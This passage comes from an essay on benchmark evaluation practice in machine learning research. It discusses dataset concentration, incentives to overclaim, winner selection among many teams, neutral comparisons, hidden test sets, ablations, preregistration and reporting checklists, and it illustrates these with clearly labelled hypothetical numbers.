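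where $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ is the average use. They multiplied the result by $n/(n-1)$ to correct for small samples. The corrected coefficient is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one.

Suppose that papers on some task use five datasets 100 times, with 68 uses of the favorite and 8 of each of the others. The corrected coefficient is 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, although the trend was weaker in language processing. In the example, a rise of that size would take the favorite from 59 uses to 68. These figures are consistent with authors playing safe, but researchers might also converge on a few datasets because those are the best ones available.

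Pressure to win also affects how authors word their conclusions. Oh, who found that the share of abstracts mentioning the state of the art often exceeds 30% at major conferences, argues that authors who hedge are at a disadvantage against authors who don't. Oh does not measure the disadvantage, but invented numbers can show how it would work. Suppose that a conference has room for a quarter of the papers it receives, and that reviewers prefer the bolder of two papers with equal evidence. An author's chance of acceptance might then be:

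| | Other authors make bold claims | Other authors hedge |
|---|---|---|
| This author makes a bold claim | 25% | 40% |
| This author hedges | 15% | 25% |

If everybody hedged, authors would get as many papers accepted as they do when everybody makes bold claims, and readers would get more accurate papers. But each author does better with a bold claim whatever the others do, so even an agreement to hedge would probably break down. Only reviewers and conferences can change how much a bold claim improves an author's chances of acceptance.

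Herrmann and colleagues quote Sculley and colleagues, who complained in 2018 that experiments had become "challenges to be 'won', rather than a process for developing insight and understanding." The demand for a win can also hurt good ideas. Dehghani and colleagues worry that research becomes too incremental because a completely new approach will at first lose to established methods that people have spent years adjusting to the same benchmark.

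### Twenty teams and one published win

Selective publication can produce false wins even if every researcher is careful and honest. Suppose that 20 teams each invent a method that is exactly as good as the baseline. Each team measures its method's gain over the baseline once, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that even the best of the 20 measured gains is at most $x$ points is

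$$P(\text{best} \le x) = \Phi(x)^{20},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The average of the best gain works out to about 1.9 points. The team that got it writes a paper, and the other 19 move on to something else. Readers see one table with a gain of almost 2 points, and on average a repetition of the experiment would show no gain at all.

A significance test gives only limited protection. If 20 teams each test a method that is no real improvement, each has a 5% chance of passing at the usual level, so the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The selection happens between teams, where no single author can see it, even if no team has tried many variants or hidden a result from coauthors.

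In reality some new methods are better than others. Let the true gains vary between teams with a standard deviation of 0.5 points around an average of zero, and keep the measurement error at 1 point. The best measured gain now averages 2.1 points. The expected true gain of the winning method is the measured gain times

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 1^2} = 0.2,$$

or about 0.4 points. The winner is a real improvement on average, but only a fifth as large as its paper reports. If the teams cut their measurement error to 0.25 points, the published gain would fall to about 1.0 and the true gain of the winner would rise to about 0.8. Better measurement would therefore make the literature look less impressive while helping it pick better methods. If the error came entirely from the limited size of the test set, this would take 16 times as many test examples.

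Statisticians can correct for this kind of selection when they know what the winner was selected from. *Inference on Winners*, by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, develops estimates and confidence intervals for cases such as the policy that did best in a randomized trial. Readers of a machine learning paper usually can't apply such a correction, because they don't know how many other teams tried something or what those teams found. Dehghani and colleagues say that authors often leave out unsuccessful experiments to avoid bad reviews. Karl and colleagues (2024), who argue for publishing more negative results, note that people tend to consider a result worth publishing if the method performs well.

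### The case for the practice

Comparisons were worse before researchers had shared tests. Around 1960, several American laboratories were writing programs to read handwritten characters, and each evaluated its method on its own data. Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs collected letters and digits from 50 people and tried other groups' methods on them. Orr and Kang report that one method with a published accuracy of 78.4% got only 19.6% on the new data. Harder handwriting or a faulty re-implementation may explain part of the drop, but without common data nobody would have known about it. Highleyman then mailed the dataset to anyone who paid for copying and postage, but warned that it was an incomplete and temporary standard.

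In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho gives the most ambitious defense of the modern practice. He attributes the rapid progress of machine learning to three habits: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and competing on public challenges with a fixed metric. When all three work smoothly, a researcher can reproduce another group's result within minutes and start changing it. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility and considers it more important than deep learning. Challenges had already driven large improvements in face, fingerprint and voice recognition with older techniques, so he thinks another family of methods could have taken deep learning's place after 2012.

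Shared tests are also cheap for most users, and their results are hard to dispute. Koch and colleagues point out that once a wealthy institution has paid for a dataset, everyone can use it, and that an agreed score lets a community judge a contribution without waiting for slower forms of evaluation. Shared tests also let newcomers win, as BBN did in speech recognition. DeepMind, an AI company, won CASP, a protein-shape prediction contest that biologists have run since 1994. However, Donoho attributes that win partly to overwhelming computing power, so an open contest does not give all entrants an equal chance.

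This is good evidence that a field benefits from shared tests, but we can learn little from it about any single table. As Friedman argued, a field can advance despite doubtful evidence because practitioners keep the methods that help. But practitioners also keep methods because they are convenient. One of Donoho's own examples is Seurat, a software package for analyzing gene activity in single cells. It spread so quickly that a colleague told Donoho nobody would take results seriously without it. Donoho looked at competing packages and concluded that people chose Seurat because it was the easiest to adopt and made attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations."

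Shared code makes a claim easier to check, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to check it. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that conferences have no robust process for correcting mistakes in accepted papers, and proposes a prestigious track for work that challenges earlier results.

### Comparisons by people with no method of their own

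There are many proposals for making research more rigorous, but little evidence that they work. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers on the subject and found that many were opinion pieces, most of which recommended strategies without evidence of their effect. Neutral comparisons, run by researchers who invented none of the methods compared, are a partial exception, because Buchka and colleagues measured how much the results of such comparisons differ from those reported by the methods' inventors.

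They studied software for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA. They looked for pairs of methods that the newer method's inventors had compared and other people had later compared again. A later paper counted as neutral if its authors had developed neither method, even if they were introducing a third. The table shows how often the newer method won, with ties counted as half a win.

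| Unit of comparison | Inventors of the newer method | Neutral researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate experiments within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

Newer methods won about 64% of neutral comparisons, so the field was making progress. But inventors found their own methods better far more often than neutral researchers did. Almost every paper in this field reported a win for its own method, so a reader could learn very little from one such win beyond what they already expected from the method being newer.

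The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The study covers one narrow field outside mainstream machine learning and was not based on a systematic search of the literature. The person who collected the results knew which papers were neutral and expected the others to be biased. Buchka and colleagues counted only wins and losses, not their size, and could not calculate confidence intervals because many of the comparisons overlap.

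A win in a neutral comparison is evidence that the lead did not come from an inventor's partiality, but other choices still affect the ranking. Herrmann and colleagues cite a neutral study of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on the datasets, the metric and how the scores were combined. Neutral researchers may also know none of the methods well, which puts methods that need expert tuning at a disadvantage.

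The main drawback of a neutral study is that researchers get little credit for the work, because they have no new method to advertise. Buchka and colleagues want journals to treat such studies as valuable contributions, and say that some, including *Genome Biology*, have started to. In machine learning, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepts reproducibility studies, and the NeurIPS conference has had a track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. Herrmann and colleagues welcome these changes but think they still put too little emphasis on true replication.

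### Hidden test sets

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) want an outside referee to score methods for predicting physical systems, because they distrust self-reported scores. To illustrate the problem, they trained a small network to fit a noisy wavy line, using points between 20 and 40 on the horizontal axis, then tested it on the range from 0 to 50. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random starting values. All the networks fit the training data about equally well, but their test errors ranged from about 29 to 185, with an average of 67. A researcher who could see the test data might keep retraining with new starting values and report an error less than half the average.

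In the contest they propose, the nonprofit Sage Bionetworks holds the test data and scores the predictions that teams upload. Each team has to publish code that reproduces its result. Teams can't use the test answers to choose their luckiest run, as long as Sage limits how often they can submit. The earlier comparison of public and final rankings in 120 Kaggle contests suggests such limits work fairly well.

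The score is then a fair measurement of one trained model, but that model comes from a single run. Two teams that submitted the same kind of network in the experiment above could get very different errors by chance. To compare methods, the referee would have to retrain each of them several times.

Another advantage of contests over results tables is that each team tunes its own method and wants it to win, so nobody has to rely on a rival to tune it fairly. But teams may have very different budgets, so a win may reflect more staff or computing power rather than a better idea. Contests such as AlgoPerf address this with fixed rules for tuning. Donoho adds that some early DARPA contests let teams keep their code secret, so the others learned who had won but not necessarily how.

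Contest organizers need fresh data, a referee and often prize money. In one contest that Donoho describes, more than 100 competitors tried to find subgroups of patients in artificial data whose true groups only the organizers knew. The top two prizes were $30,000 and $15,000. Orr and Kang report that a Kaggle contest on detecting essays written by language models offered over $110,000 and had attracted 2,516 teams by December 2023.

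### Ablations

None of this shows why a method won. To find out, researchers use ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method at a time. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt criticized papers that fail to identify the sources of their gains, and asked for experiments that rule out alternative explanations. In metric learning, for example, where the claimed advances turned out to be marginal, papers had introduced new network layers and optimizers along with their central idea, according to Raff and colleagues.

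Suppose that a paper introduces a new network design and also uses a newer training recipe. It reports 77% for the new method and 70% for the old one. Running the two missing combinations might give these accuracies:

| | Old recipe (%) | New recipe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 70 | 75 |
| New design | 71 | 77 |

With the recipe held fixed, the new design adds only 1 or 2 of the 7 points. There may also be no single correct way to divide up a gain. Here, removing the new design from the full method loses 2 points and removing the new recipe loses 6. These add up to 8 rather than 7 because each part helps slightly more when the other is present.

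The old design with the new recipe is the most useful combination to test when judging the paper's claim, but authors have little reason to test it. Raff and colleagues cite a study that did something similar, applying techniques introduced with a newer family of models to older recurrent networks. The techniques worked there too, and combining the approaches gave better results than before.

A careful ablation is evidence of what caused a gain on the benchmarks the researchers used, but it can require many experiments. With five new parts, testing the full method and removing one part at a time takes 6 versions, while testing every combination takes $2^5 = 32$. Each version also needs its own tuning. If researchers tune only the full method, the reduced versions are weak baselines, and every part will look more important than it is. Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers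 identify the contribution of each new part and give all the methods they compare the same tuning budget.

### Protocols registered in advance

Eimer and colleagues distinguish exploratory research, which looks for new questions, from confirmatory research, which tests a definite hypothesis. Herrmann and colleagues argue that most machine learning experiments are exploratory but that authors present them as confirmatory. An author may have changed the method, the datasets and the metric many times before producing the final table.

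Researchers can make a comparison confirmatory by registering a protocol before they run it, stating the methods, datasets, tuning budgets and analysis. If they keep to the protocol, readers know that they did not make these choices to produce a win, and a significance test has its nominal error rate. Salaudeen and Hardt similarly fixed the tuning rules for ImageNot in advance.

Registration alone would not solve the problem of the 20 teams, because each could register an honest protocol and still only the luckiest might publish. But if a journal agreed, before seeing any results, to publish all 20, readers would see that the gains averaged about zero.

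Registration is also harder to enforce in machine learning than in medicine, where researchers can't know how patients will respond before treating them. A machine learning researcher can download a public dataset, run the whole experiment, and register the protocol afterward. A registered protocol is therefore most convincing if it uses data that did not exist, or that nobody could access, when the researchers wrote it. Registration also prevents researchers from fixing a bad design halfway through unless they report the change. Herrmann and colleagues mention early efforts to introduce registration in machine learning but doubt that practical changes of this kind are enough without a change in attitudes.

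### Checklists, conference rules and wording

Reporting checklists take less work. Oh uses medicine as a model. The CONSORT checklist requires authors to disclose how they conducted a clinical trial, and GRADE rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Oh says that both improved practice without requiring new experiments, but gives no figures. In machine learning, Oh points to the ML Reproducibility Checklist and to REFORMS, a set of reporting recommendations for scientists who use machine learning.

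A completed checklist helps readers find out what the researchers did, but it does not make a comparison fair. If researchers publish all their code and data but never tuned the baseline, anyone can reproduce their result exactly, including the unfair advantage. Oh makes a related complaint that current standards prioritize whether others can replicate a result over whether the comparison is valid.

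Conference rules in 2025 and 2026 addressed only part of the problem. The author checklist mentioned earlier includes a question about statistical uncertainty, but Oh still saw no penalty for overclaiming in 2026. Oh wants conferences to ask reviewers whether a paper's wording matches its results, and to ask authors how robust their conclusions are. Reviewers should also think carefully before demanding more baselines or a comparison with the latest record, since such requests push authors to pursue small leads over other methods.

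Authors can change their wording without running new experiments. In the earlier five-task example, method A had a higher average than method B but lost four of the five tasks. "A achieves state-of-the-art performance" suggests that A is generally better, which the scores contradict. "A has the highest average on these five tasks because of a 15-point lead on one of them, and trails B by 2 points on each of the others" is accurate and gives readers enough information to choose between the methods. Such wording doesn't strengthen the evidence, and an author who adopts it alone may lose out to rivals who make bolder claims. Oh expects some readers to take even "ranks first on this benchmark" as a claim of general superiority, and therefore recommends printing the win rate and effect size next to it.
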